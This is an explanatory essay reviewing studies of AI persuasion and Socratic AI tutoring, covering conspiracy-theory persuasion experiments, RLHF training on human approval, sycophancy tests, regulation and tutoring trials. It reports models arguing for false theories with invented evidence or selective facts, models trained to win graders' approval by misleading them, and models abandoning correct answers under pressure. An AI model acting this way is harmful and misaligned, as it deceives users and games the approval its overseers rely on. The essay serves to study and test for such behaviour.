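| 4: Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | +9.2 |
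| 4: Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | −2.4 |

In every study except the third, the instructions allowed the system to invent evidence. Under those instructions, GPT-4o was not measurably more persuasive when it argued for the truth, and the differences in Studies 1 and 2 could easily be chance. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference. The ordinary model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the version without safeguards.

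In Study 1, accurate arguments were more likely than misleading ones to change people's beliefs by a large amount, which the averages don't show. Of the people who heard arguments against their theory, 16% lowered their belief in it by at least 40 points, while only 7% of those who heard arguments for it raised their belief by that much. Misleading arguments persuaded many people that there might be something in the theory, while accurate ones persuaded a smaller number to abandon it.

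In Study 1, participants rated the strength of the misleading system's arguments at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the system that argued against the theory, and said the misleading system told them more that was new. Study 2 gave similar results. Participants may have rated the misleading system higher partly because it agreed with them, since they had chosen theories they found somewhat credible. But when Costello and colleagues pooled all four studies, including only conversations in which the system argued its assigned side, they reported higher ratings for the system arguing against the theory. This is hard to reconcile with the separate results, so the ratings show only that people can like a misleading AI system at least as much as an accurate one.

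Corrections worked, at least immediately. After the misleading conversations in Study 1, the researchers told participants that the system might have used false information, and a second AI system rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to nearly six points below where it had started. But participants were corrected within minutes by a system that had the whole transcript, and few people misled by a chatbot in ordinary life will get a correction that is so prompt or so well informed.

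In Study 3 the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims. This cut the rise in belief from 11.9 points to 4.55 and made little difference to the fall. In about 15% of conversations the system did not argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it while setting out the facts. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the effect it had in Study 2, although only 5.9% of its supporting claims were false. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, since the system could dwell on suggestive facts and leave out the context that explained them. A tester who only checks each claim for accuracy would miss the paltering.

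The table leaves out GPT-5.2, which mostly refused to promote the false theory. When told to, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations, and belief fell by 14 points. The other three models in Study 4 complied at least 88% of the time. About 41% of Claude's claims supporting the theory were false, compared with 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's. Claude still raised belief the most of the three, so a higher share of false claims did not mean more persuasion.

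Participants in Study 4 also wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. The share who would publicly post in favour of the theory fell by about 24 percentage points when the system had argued against it, but rose by no more than nine points with any model that had argued for it. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, which would help true claims spread more than false ones.

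So a tester cannot assume a truth advantage. With these models, it depended on what the developers had trained the system to refuse and on the instructions it received. The studies also cover only cases where someone assigned the AI system a side. An ordinary chatbot usually chooses its own answer, so a tester also has to count how often it takes the false side without being told to.

### Persuasion by quantity

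An AI system can be more persuasive than a person by giving more arguments, even if its arguments are no better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, the persuader and the participant discussed a British policy question in writing. AI systems moved people's agreement by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved it by 8.3 points, although they had helped to choose the questions and had prepared for about eight hours. Professional canvassers moved it by 6.9. In the fourth experiment, the AI system raised donations to Save the Children by 21p out of a £1 bonus, and canvassers raised them by 7p.

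The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, which cut its factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Under these limits, the AI was no more persuasive than debaters who had spent eight hours training against it.

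The total number of claims a persuader made predicted how much people changed their views better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods, as the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may give people less chance to think of objections. A debater who produces 54 words every minute and a half gives the other person time to ask whether the last point was true.

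These experiments measured only persuasion. They do not show whether people ended up better informed, because nobody can score a policy opinion as right or wrong. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied a case where the AI system was usually on the right side, arguing people out of conspiracy theories they already believed. In the first of two experiments, they removed one feature of the conversation at a time to see which mattered.

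| Change to the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 10.9 |
| The AI informs but does not try to persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI writes about half as much | 13.8 |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The AI uses no evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Removing the evidence and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. This is an encouraging sign that people respond to evidence, but it doesn't show that they can recognise good evidence, because the system never argued for the theories. When other systems argued for the theories with invented facts, people's beliefs shifted in that direction too.

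The second notable row from *Just the Facts* is about length. Halving what the system wrote did not measurably reduce persuasion, but this may still be consistent with the idea that quantity persuades. In the data from Hackenburg and colleagues, persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling added about the same amount. Cutting the claims from 37 to 12 lowered persuasion by 4.2 points. On the same pattern, the cut in *Just the Facts*, from 26 claims to 18, should lower it by only about 1.5 points, and that experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points.

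The experiment could also have missed a modest effect of telling people that the AI would try to change their minds. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that such a disclosure does reduce persuasion. In that study, 95.7% of the chatbot's claims passed the accuracy threshold, so the warning weakened arguments that rested largely on true claims. A general warning is therefore a poor test of manipulation, because a listener told that a system will try to persuade her may discount good evidence along with bad. A more useful disclosure would tell her how the system selected what to say, for example that it left out every study on the other side.

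### What readers like and what the rules of debate reward

In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) tried to separate sounding persuasive from arguing well. They staged 192 debates about the role of government in health care, immigration and welfare. The debaters were 13 computer science students and nine AI set-ups (three models, each used alone and in two more elaborate versions). Under the formal rules, a debater lost by conceding the opponent's original claim or withdrawing their own. Separately, 3,234 people compared excerpts from the debates and chose the more persuasive speaker.

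Readers ranked the nine AI set-ups in the top nine places. Under the formal rules, a student whom readers had ranked 15th came first, and students took five of the top ten places. The two set-ups that readers liked best dropped to 13th and 14th.

The gap between the rankings does not establish that AI systems sound better than they argue, because each AI debater judged for itself whether it had lost. A system that rarely conceded would therefore place higher in the formal ranking than one that conceded easily, whatever the quality of their arguments. Conceding a good objection is also one sign of arguing for truth, so a low place could be to a system's credit. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest comparing the results with those of a neutral adjudicator. They did not test whether the gap could be due to chance.

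The comparison shows that the choice of measure can change who wins. But neither ranking involved checking whether the debaters' claims were true, and a neutral adjudicator applying the same rules would not check this either, so a tester needs someone to check the claims separately.

### How training can reward convincing errors

Readers' preferences matter more when developers use them for training. Suppose half of a language model's answers are right, and hurried graders approve 80% of the right answers and 45% of the wrong ones, or 62.5% overall. Approval would rise to 75% if the model got about 86% of its answers right. It would also rise to 75% if still only half the answers were right but the wrong ones became convincing enough for graders to approve 70% of them. Training on human approval rewards both changes equally, and the second may be easier.

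Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that this happened. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, using automatic stand-ins for human approval. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program. After the training they approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work, but its accuracy barely improved. They also approved more of the work that was wrong:

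| Task and source of reward | Wrong work approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward made for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models defended wrong answers with selected or invented quotations and made their arguments more consistent. Their faulty programs were harder to read and passed the simple tests that graders usually wrote.

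Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, then found serious problems in the code. The code cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer to about 86–88% of the questions. The automatic grader was not given any of the story, so it could not check whether an answer was right. Under these conditions, the model could hardly learn to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two story experiments with the full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

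They changed several things at once in that rerun, and they did not repeat the study with human judges or rerun the programming experiment, where the code cut off about a third of the problems. They accept that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead, but doubt that these experiments show how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

The figures from Wen and colleagues are therefore weak evidence about ordinary training. They may still describe what happens when neither the model nor the grader has the information to tell a right answer from a wrong one, so only plausibility is rewarded. This could matter more as AI systems take on work that people find hard to check. The shopping assistant that Liang and colleagues trained for customer satisfaction shows a separate risk, because it had the relevant facts and still misreported them.

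A developer can test whether training has made a model more misleading by having people with limited time judge a sample of its answers before and after training, while experts with no time limit establish which answers are right. If the people with limited time approve a larger share of the wrong answers after training, the model has become better at misleading them, even if its overall approval and accuracy have both risen.

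### Does the AI change its mind for good reasons?

Socrates asked people to answer questions as well as listen, and a tester can ask the same of an AI system. A system that changes its answer whenever someone disagrees is sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with users regardless of the evidence. Users can't rely on its agreement to check their reasoning. But a system that never changes its answer is no better, because it can't correct its own mistakes.

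Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, measured both faults. They gave eight language models multiple-choice questions, then challenged their answers with a different one from another model. When the first answer was wrong, the challenge was right. The persuasion rate is how often the model switched to the challenge's answer. The correction rate is the percentage of wrong answers the model dropped minus the percentage of right answers it dropped.

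| Form of the challenge | Persuasion rate | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model compares the two answers side by side | 43.6% | 24.6 |
| A user presents the full reasoning for the other answer | 56.1% | 21.1 |
| A user says "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 53.8% | 22.0 |
| A user presents only the other answer for assessment | 24.1% | 15.2 |
| A user says "The answer should be C." | 84.5% | 17.1 |

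The last two challenges contain the same information and no argument. Yet the models switched more than three times as often when the user asserted the answer, giving up about 93% of their wrong answers and 76% of their right ones. Some models may have read the assertion as an instruction from someone who knew the answer, which would make switching more reasonable but no more useful to the user. If a user initially thinks C is as likely to be right as the model's answer, a switch to C after this challenge should raise her confidence in C only from 50% to 55%.

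The correction rate can also mislead. In the example at the start of this section, the AI system changed 30 of the listener's 40 wrong answers and 30 of her 60 right ones. Her correction rate is 75 minus 50, or 25 points. That is higher than any in the table, but she is no more accurate than before. Kim and Khashabi avoided this problem by starting with roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Most models in use are right much more than half the time. If a model began with 90 right answers out of 100 and a user challenged each one with "The answer should be", it would finish with about 31 right at the average rates in the experiment. A tester should report changes from wrong to right separately from changes from right to wrong, and work out the effect for a realistic starting accuracy.

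Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, removed most of the social pressure. After a model answered a question correctly, they showed it an argument for a wrong answer without saying that anyone disagreed. The seven models gave up between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers. Within one family, Qwen3.5, the rate fell from 64.3% for the smallest model to 17.5% for the largest, but size did not predict the differences between families.

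Telling a model that it had written the bad argument itself in an earlier session made it switch 7.1 points more often on average, even though this gave it no new evidence about the question. For the smallest Qwen model, the increase was 18.7 points. Longer arguments made two of the smaller models switch more often, but the most stable models switched slightly less often when arguments were longer, though that drop could be due to chance.

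Nikeghbal and colleagues challenged only correct answers, so a model that ignored every argument would get a perfect score. Their test therefore also needs challenges to wrong answers. To find out whether a model responds to reasons or to pressure, a tester can vary the two independently, challenging the same answer with a sound argument, a faulty argument and a bare assertion, each once in neutral words and once from an insistent user. A model that responds to reasons will change its answer when the argument gets better, not when the user gets more insistent. Both studies used multiple-choice questions, and the second switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems in ordinary use.

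### What developers and the law require

Developers' published standards forbid misleading people as well as lying to them. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, tells them not to create false impressions, even through technically true statements or selective emphasis. It also says that wanting to influence someone in a way Claude would not be comfortable disclosing is a warning sign. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, tells OpenAI's models not to be sycophantic, and not to steer users towards the models' own agenda by hiding relevant facts or emphasising one side.

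These standards match the tests well. Checking for omissions tests for selective emphasis, telling listeners how the system chose its evidence tests whether it still influences them once they know, and the rebuttal studies measure sycophancy. But a model may not follow a written standard. Claude Opus 4.6 argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations in which the researchers told it to. GPT-5.2 came much closer to meeting the standards in both documents. Both developers also allow their models to write one-sided arguments on request, such as a debating speech for a student. The student knows the speech is one-sided, but the participants in the conspiracy studies did not know what instructions the system had.

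Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act sets a narrower standard. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

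An experiment that measures only beliefs cannot show a breach of Article 5. If a chatbot raises someone's belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points, it has misled them, but they may not have made a decision or come to harm. A regulator would also need to know what people did afterwards, for example whether they refused a treatment. A chatbot can therefore comply with Article 5 and still fail every test of whether it informs people.

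### A test in eight steps

Suppose a health service wants to know whether a chatbot that answers questions about vaccines informs the public. It could proceed in this order:

1. Choose questions that experts have settled. For each one, write down in advance the facts that a full answer should contain.
2. Ask participants each question and record their answers and confidence. Include enough people who start out right, since only they can show whether the chatbot does harm.
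3. Let some participants talk to the chatbot as the public would, with no assigned side. Count how often it supports the wrong answer.
4. For other participants, assign the chatbot at random to the true or the false side, and give a further group a conversation about something else. Ask everyone the questions again. Report changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong separately, and calculate the truth advantage.
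5. Have people who do not know which side the chatbot was on check its claims. Compare what it said with the list from the first step to find what it left out.
6. Repeat the conversations with new participants, and tell half of them how the chatbot chose its evidence, to see whether it still persuades them.
7. Challenge the chatbot's own right and wrong answers with sound arguments, faulty arguments and bare assertions.
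8. Correct everyone who heard the false side before they leave. Ask the participants from the third step the same questions again some months later.

The third step measures what the chatbot does for the public now, and the fourth measures what it could do if someone instructed it to mislead. The health service should not average the two results. A chatbot that helps people in ordinary use but misleads them when told to may be safe for the health service to run, but not safe to give to a company selling an unproven remedy.

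The fourth step needs many participants. The first study by Costello and colleagues had 1,092 people, which was enough to estimate the truth advantage only to within about 2.5 points. Halving that margin would take about four times as many people. The health service can save money by doing the seventh step early, because that step needs no participants and may show that the chatbot is too unreliable to be worth testing further.

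### Does laboratory persuasion carry over to ordinary life?

A sceptic can accept all these results and still doubt that they matter outside an experiment. Researchers pay participants to read what the AI writes and to reply. In the experiments on policy questions, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and few people would give a stranger's argument that much time. The participants also heard from nobody arguing the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues note that for mass persuasion, the number of people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is.

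The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of their participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect in this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI's nor the canvassers' effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months. A single conversation with an AI system is therefore unlikely to change most people's views permanently.

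Many people talk to chatbots every week, but no experiment described here measured the effect of hundreds of conversations with the same system. The effect could build up, or people could learn to discount what they hear. Costello and colleagues found signs of both. People who trusted AI more shifted their views further in whichever direction the system argued, while frequent users of AI shifted theirs less. Frequent users may have differed from others to begin with, so the second finding does not show that using AI often makes people harder to mislead.

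The objection casts more doubt on the size of the effects than on the comparison between true and false claims. If people are half as attentive outside the laboratory, arguments for true and false claims may both lose half their force. But ordinary life could also change the comparison. Someone who can look up a claim or ask a doctor may catch an error that a participant in a chat window would miss, while people with a choice of chatbots may settle on one that agrees with them.

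The health service could find out by running a longer trial. It could offer the chatbot to a random half of the patients who volunteer and let them use it as they like for six months. It could then test what both halves know about vaccines and compare how many people in each half got the ones their doctors recommended.

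## How to judge an AI tutor that teaches by questions

Developers often call AI tutors that teach by questions Socratic. Such a tutor may state almost nothing that a tester can check for truth, unlike a chatbot that argues for a claim. The tutor influences the learner through what it asks, the order of its questions, and which replies it accepts.

People use the word "Socratic" for two different activities. When Socrates asked Laches what courage was, neither man had an answer. His questions examined Laches' beliefs, and any of the beliefs they compared could have turned out to be false. A teacher who asks a pupil how to find the area of a triangle already knows the answer, and her questions, which may be just as short, steer the pupil to it.

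An AI tutor can reasonably use questions to steer a pupil towards an answer. A maths teacher ought to know the answer, and a pupil who works it out with help may understand it better than one who reads it. Steering misleads the pupil when the tutor presents it as open inquiry, or when the question has no settled answer.

### The slave boy and the square

Socrates does both in Plato's *Meno*. He wants to show Meno, a young visitor, that people can find knowledge in themselves without a teacher. He calls over one of Meno's slaves, a boy who has never studied geometry, and draws a square with sides two feet long and an area of four square feet. He asks the boy how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be.

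The boy says the sides must be twice as long. Socrates draws that square, and the boy finds that its area is 16, not eight. He then tries three feet, which gives nine. Socrates tells him he can point to the line instead of giving a number, and the boy swears he doesn't know. So far Socrates has mostly examined the boy's beliefs. The boy proposed both wrong answers and could see from the drawing why they failed.

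Socrates then takes over. He has four of the original squares arranged to form the large one, and he draws a diagonal across each so that the diagonals make a tilted square in the middle. He asks whether each diagonal cuts its square in half, and the boy agrees. The tilted square contains four of these halves, each with an area of two, so its area is eight, and the side they were looking for is the diagonal of the original square. The boy counted and agreed, but Socrates supplied the idea of using the diagonal.

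Readers have long objected that these questions give the answer away. Socrates invites Meno to catch him teaching instead of asking, but "Doesn't this line cut the square in half?" comes close to telling the boy that it does. The objection weakens Socrates' argument that the boy already had the knowledge. It matters less to someone who only wants the boy to learn geometry, because the boy could look at the figure and count the halves without trusting Socrates. The dialogue doesn't show whether he did. If Socrates had drawn a line that cut the square unequally and asked the same question, the boy might still have said yes.

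Socrates does not claim that the boy has knowledge yet. He compares the boy's new opinions to a dream and says the boy would need to be asked the same questions many times and in many forms to gain knowledge.

A modern experiment supports this caution. Goldin, Pezzatti and colleagues (2011), in *From ancient Greece to modern education*, put Socrates' problem and his questions to people in Argentina, 58 of them according to *Socratic method tested* (2011). The script has fifty questions, according to *Producing or reproducing reasoning?*, an account of later work with the same dialogue. Where the boy had made a mistake, the vast majority of participants made the same one, although many other wrong answers were possible. But after following every question, including those about the diagonal, almost half could not double the area of a square of a different size.

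The shared mistakes suggest that Socrates' early questions bring out beliefs people really hold. The failures at the end show that someone can agree to every step of a proof and still not learn the method. They do not show that teaching by questions works less well than explaining, since some people who hear an explanation would also fail the test.

### Questions against explanations

Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, compared the two using an AI tutor. They recruited 400 adults online, none of whom could write an equation for a simple fencing problem. Each participant tried three practice problems, about a fence with a gate, a fence with internal dividers, and a fence made of two materials with different prices. After each attempt they received one of four kinds of feedback:

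- the correct equation;
- the correct equation with a diagram and a general explanation written in advance;
- the same material plus, after a mistake, a short AI-written explanation of what that participant had done wrong;
- a chat with a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which asked guiding questions and stated the answer only if the participant had not found it after six replies.

The tutor led participants to the right equation after 131 of their 206 errors (64%). Everyone then took a test without help. On harder versions of the three practised problems, the tutored group scored 9 percentage points above the average of the two groups who read explanations. This difference is 0.24 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how spread out the scores are), enough to move an average person past about 9% of the others.

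Asher and colleagues had publicly predicted that the tutor would bring no benefit, so they were not looking for this result. But it only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.048). The advantage did not extend to a problem about a fence with a missing side, which nobody had practised, or to one that combined a missing section, a gate and different prices. The general and personal explanations did about equally well, and neither was reliably better than showing the correct equation.

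The tutoring took 13.3 minutes on average, while the groups who read explanations needed about seven. With the same time, those groups could have tried nearly six problems instead of three, so the trial does not show that questions are better than an equal amount of time spent on ordinary practice. The test came a few minutes after the session, so it measured immediate learning rather than retention.

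Despite the extra time, the tutored group found the session more interesting and less frustrating. They also felt better prepared for the test than the groups who read explanations. The difference was 0.52 SD, about twice their actual advantage on the practised problems. A school that judges a tutor by asking pupils how much they learned could easily overestimate how much it teaches.

### Which questions examine and which steer

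In one of the published chats with this tutor, the problem is about a dog daycare that has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard. One of the sides of length *x* has a 10-foot gate that needs no fencing. The correct equation is 2*x* + 2*y* − 10 = 500, but the participant wrote *x* + 2*y* = 500.

The tutor praised the participant for using *x* and *y*, which the problem specified. It then asked for the perimeter of a rectangle with no gate. This question steered the participant toward the tutor's own method, which was to start with the whole rectangle and subtract from it. The tutor had not asked why they wrote only one *x*. The participant answered 2*x* + 2*y* = 500.

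Next the tutor asked how the gate affects the amount of fencing. This question comes closest to an examining one, because the participant had to explain what they thought. They replied that they didn't need that side, so they had removed one *x*, which showed that they had treated the gate as taking up the whole side. The tutor could not have known this from the first equation, because someone who forgot that a rectangle has four sides might write the same one.

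The tutor then said the participant was on the right track "by wanting to subtract the gate's opening", although the participant had subtracted the whole side. The tutor asked whether the gate fills the whole side or just 10 feet of it, and how to write the length of that side with only the 10 feet taken off. By then the question nearly contained the answer, and the participant replied 2*x* + 2*y* − 10 = 500.

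This was reasonable teaching, and it corrected the mistake. But the tutor could have explored the participant's reasoning more by first asking how they got *x* + 2*y*, and by asking when that equation would be right. It is right for a yard with one side entirely open, as in the screening problem, where a river replaced one side. The participant would then have learned what was sensible in their answer as well as what was wrong with it.

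### What happened in schools and universities

The adults in that experiment were paid, and the chat opened after every attempt, whereas pupils can usually choose whether to use a tutor. Khanmigo, which the non-profit Khan Academy released in 2023, withholds answers and asks guiding questions. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested it for two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where pupils who were behind in maths already had a daily remedial session. They randomly chose one or two grades in each school to spend that session on Khan Academy's exercises, with Khanmigo one click away. The other grades kept their usual mix of lessons and software.

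The chosen grades gained about 0.06 to 0.08 SD more per school year. Earlier research had found similar gains from Khan Academy's exercises without an AI tutor. Sal Khan, the organisation's founder, emphasises a larger figure, 0.14 SD, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. This is the estimate for pupils who took part for a full year, but like the smaller figures, it measures the exercises and the tutor together.

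The tutor probably added little because pupils rarely wrote to it. In the second year 96% of them tried it, but the typical pupil wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The largest group, 39.4%, were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions. Oreopoulos and Low point out that pupils may give bare answers because they are doing what a Socratic tutor asks, and most of Cleinias' replies to Socrates would count as bare answers too.

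Barshay (2026) reports in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* that many pupils tried to get answers from Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, and largely stopped using it when it asked questions instead. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat open automatically, but this did not detectably change how often pupils wrote to it. Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo. Barshay reports that it now gives little more than a hint and encouragement to pupils who ask for help before trying a problem, but appears automatically after a wrong answer to work through it with them.

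This brings it closer to the fence tutor, and there is some evidence for the change. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), which reports a one-week trial in the same district, found the most promising results when AI help was part of exercises that pupils repeated until they had mastered them. A week later, those pupils scored about 3 percentage points higher than pupils using conventional software, according to FutureEd's *From the Field*. The difference was only marginally significant.

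A British trial had better results, but people supervised the AI. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) covers 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five schools. Pupils who got a maths question wrong received a prewritten hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. The researchers had told LearnLM to be Socratic, and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced each message before the pupil saw it. Pupils then answered the first question on the next topic correctly 56.2% of the time after a hint, 60.7% after a human tutor and 66.2% after LearnLM.

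LearnLM's advantage over hints is fairly convincing, but its 5.5-point advantage over human tutors is not, because the plausible range (−1.4 to 12.4 points) includes zero. Some of its questions did examine the pupil's reasoning. One tutor said that it prompted questions like "what made you think that was the answer?", where she had previously tried to identify the misconception herself. But when tutors edited its messages, the most common reason was to keep the questions from exasperating the pupil. Some pupils had the right answer and wanted to move on, while LearnLM kept asking deeper questions.

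Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied what happens when a chatbot gives students answers. High-school students practised maths with ordinary GPT-4, with a version that gave hints but withheld the answer, or without AI. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI can harm learning*, reports that practice scores rose by 48% with ordinary GPT-4 and by 127% with the hints. Once the AI was taken away, students who had used ordinary GPT-4 did 17% worse than those who had practised without AI. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, most of the students using ordinary GPT-4 had just asked for the answer, and the answers it gave were right only 51% of the time.

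The hints largely removed this harm. Students who used them more than doubled their practice scores but learned no more than students who practised with a textbook and notes. A score earned with a tutor's help is therefore very weak evidence of learning.

The most discouraging result comes from a University of Maryland experiment with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in autumn 2025. Liu, Sweet and colleagues describe it in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. They randomly gave half the instructors an AI assistant for their courses. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and lowered recorded participation, such as quizzes and discussion posts, by 0.90.

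Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, doubts that the assistant caused the lower grades. Only about 15% of the students with access used it, and about 40% of those used it in only one session. If the harm came only from using it, the average user's grade would have had to fall by about 2.5 SD (0.37 ÷ 0.15), enough to take someone from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. This is a strong objection to the claim that using the assistant lowered grades. Access might have changed how instructors taught or how students behaved even without use, but showing that would take separate evidence. With about 15 instructors on each side, a few harsh graders could also have skewed the result by chance.

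We can learn little about teaching by questions from the Maryland trial. Bartanen notes that the assistant explained things directly unless an instructor changed the setting, and that only two instructors had it set to guide students towards an answer at the end of the term.

| Trial | What the AI did | Later results |
|---|---|---|
| Asher and colleagues | Questioned after each attempt, and eventually gave the answer | Better than explanations, on practised problem types only |
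| Oreopoulos and Low | Questioned, when pupils used it | About the same as exercises without AI |
| LearnLM Team | Questioned, with a human editing | Better than hints, and perhaps than human tutors |
| Bastani and colleagues, restricted version | Gave hints | About the same as practice without AI |
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary GPT-4 | Gave answers | Worse than practice without AI |
| Liu and colleagues | Mostly explained, to the few who used it | Lower grades, for unclear reasons |

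These results favour tutors that wait for a real attempt and then help the learner to finish. They don't show that the questions cause the benefit, and none of these trials compared questions that examine with questions that steer. The evidence is growing quickly. AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 20 studies in March that could show cause and effect, and 52 in November.

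### Saying too much, too little or the wrong thing

A questioning tutor fails most obviously when it gives the answer away. *Beyond Direct Answering* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on science questions that Chinese primary-school children had typed into a website. The models had not been told to teach by questions, so the test measured how they answer by default. In over 96% of opening replies, they used a key term that a Socratic tutor should have let the child discover, such as "photosynthesis" when a child asked why plants need sunlight. A small model with Socratic instructions gave away a key term in 30% of conversations, and further training reduced this to 13%. Those two figures come from only 30 questions, with another AI model playing the child.

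Counting key terms is also a crude measure. Hearing the word "photosynthesis" doesn't teach a child how a plant makes food, and a tutor can give the whole explanation without using the word. The fence tutor's last question would pass a similar check for the equation, because the tutor had not written it.

A tutor can be just as unhelpful when it withholds a name or fact that the learner has no way of working out. Socrates led the boy to the right line with questions, but then told him that experts call it the diagonal. A pupil who doesn't know what "perimeter" means needs a definition, and more questions about the perimeter will only frustrate them.

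Pisan (2026), in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, describes a programming tutor designed to avoid both mistakes. It has eight levels of help, from encouragement to the full solution. The levels in between include a leading question, a description of the method and a worked example of a different problem. Ordinary software sets the highest level allowed based on the student's record, not on what the student writes, so begging doesn't raise it. Students who know less get more help. Pisan also counts blocking honest requests as a failure, because frustrated students will go back to an ordinary chatbot. He tested the system with scripted students, which can show whether the tutor follows its rules but not whether anyone learns from it.

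In 2025 Anthropic introduced a learning mode for Claude, OpenAI a study mode for ChatGPT and Google a Guided Learning mode for Gemini. In these modes the chatbot asks questions, breaks a problem into steps and checks what the student has understood, instead of giving a finished answer. But the student chooses the mode and can easily switch back to an ordinary chatbot, so it mainly helps people who already want to work the problem out. Companies also change these modes often, so a teacher should try the current version and ask it for the answer several times before recommending it.

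A tutor can also praise wrong reasoning. Language models tend to agree with their users, and a tutor has to encourage the learner too. The fence tutor credited the participant with an idea they hadn't had. This did no harm, because its next question corrected the mistake. If it had stopped at the praise, the participant would have had no reason to change anything.

A pupil can also reach a right answer through bad or incomplete reasoning. In one exchange that Oreopoulos and Low paraphrase, a pupil correctly answers that an angle is 60 degrees, and Khanmigo asks how they worked it out. The pupil explains that the angle was smaller than 90 degrees and all the other options were bigger. That is a sensible way to pick from a list, but it doesn't show that the pupil could find the angle without one. The pupil's method came to light only because Khanmigo asked a follow-up question after the correct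 answer.

### When the tutor may be wrong

When a tutor and a learner disagree about algebra, the tutor is usually right. A tutor that assumes the same about politics or ethics can steer people's opinions while seeming only to help them think.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, built a tutor that teaches people to spot fallacies in American presidential debates. It divides an argument into a claim, the grounds for it and the assumption that connects them. For example, the argument that a candidate is unfit for office because his friend was involved in scandals assumes that a friend's scandals reflect on the candidate. The tutor asks for evidence if the learner has given none, then for the missing assumption, and argues back once the learner's argument is complete.

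Shi and colleagues designed their tutor this way because ordinary language models did badly in a pilot with simulated students. In 53% of the conversations, the model never explicitly challenged the student's argument, and in 60% it repeated what the student had said without adding anything. Twenty people later tried the new tutor and rated it above ordinary models. This is encouraging, but the fence experiment showed how far people's impressions can differ from what they learn, so people who like the tutor may still miss fallacies.

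The tutor also assumes from the start that the argument is fallacious and the learner is wrong to defend it. The researchers scored tutors partly on whether they held their position, which is reasonable because language models often give in to bad arguments. But in the researchers' example, the learner later replies that the candidate's own problems came to light after his friend's. If that is true, it is a much better argument than the original. A good tutor would say that the friend's scandals still prove nothing, but that the candidate's own conduct might. A tutor that only defends its first position could leave the learner thinking that the candidate must be fit for office because one argument against him was bad. A tutor could also favour a party without saying anything false, by taking most of its examples of bad arguments from the other side.

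Moral questions are harder still, because they may have no agreed answer. In 2020 the philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed an AI Socratic assistant for moral reasoning. It would ask people for their reasons, supply relevant facts, point out unclear terms and contradictions, and leave the decision to them. Others had suggested systems that would make moral decisions for people, or give advice based on values a person had entered.

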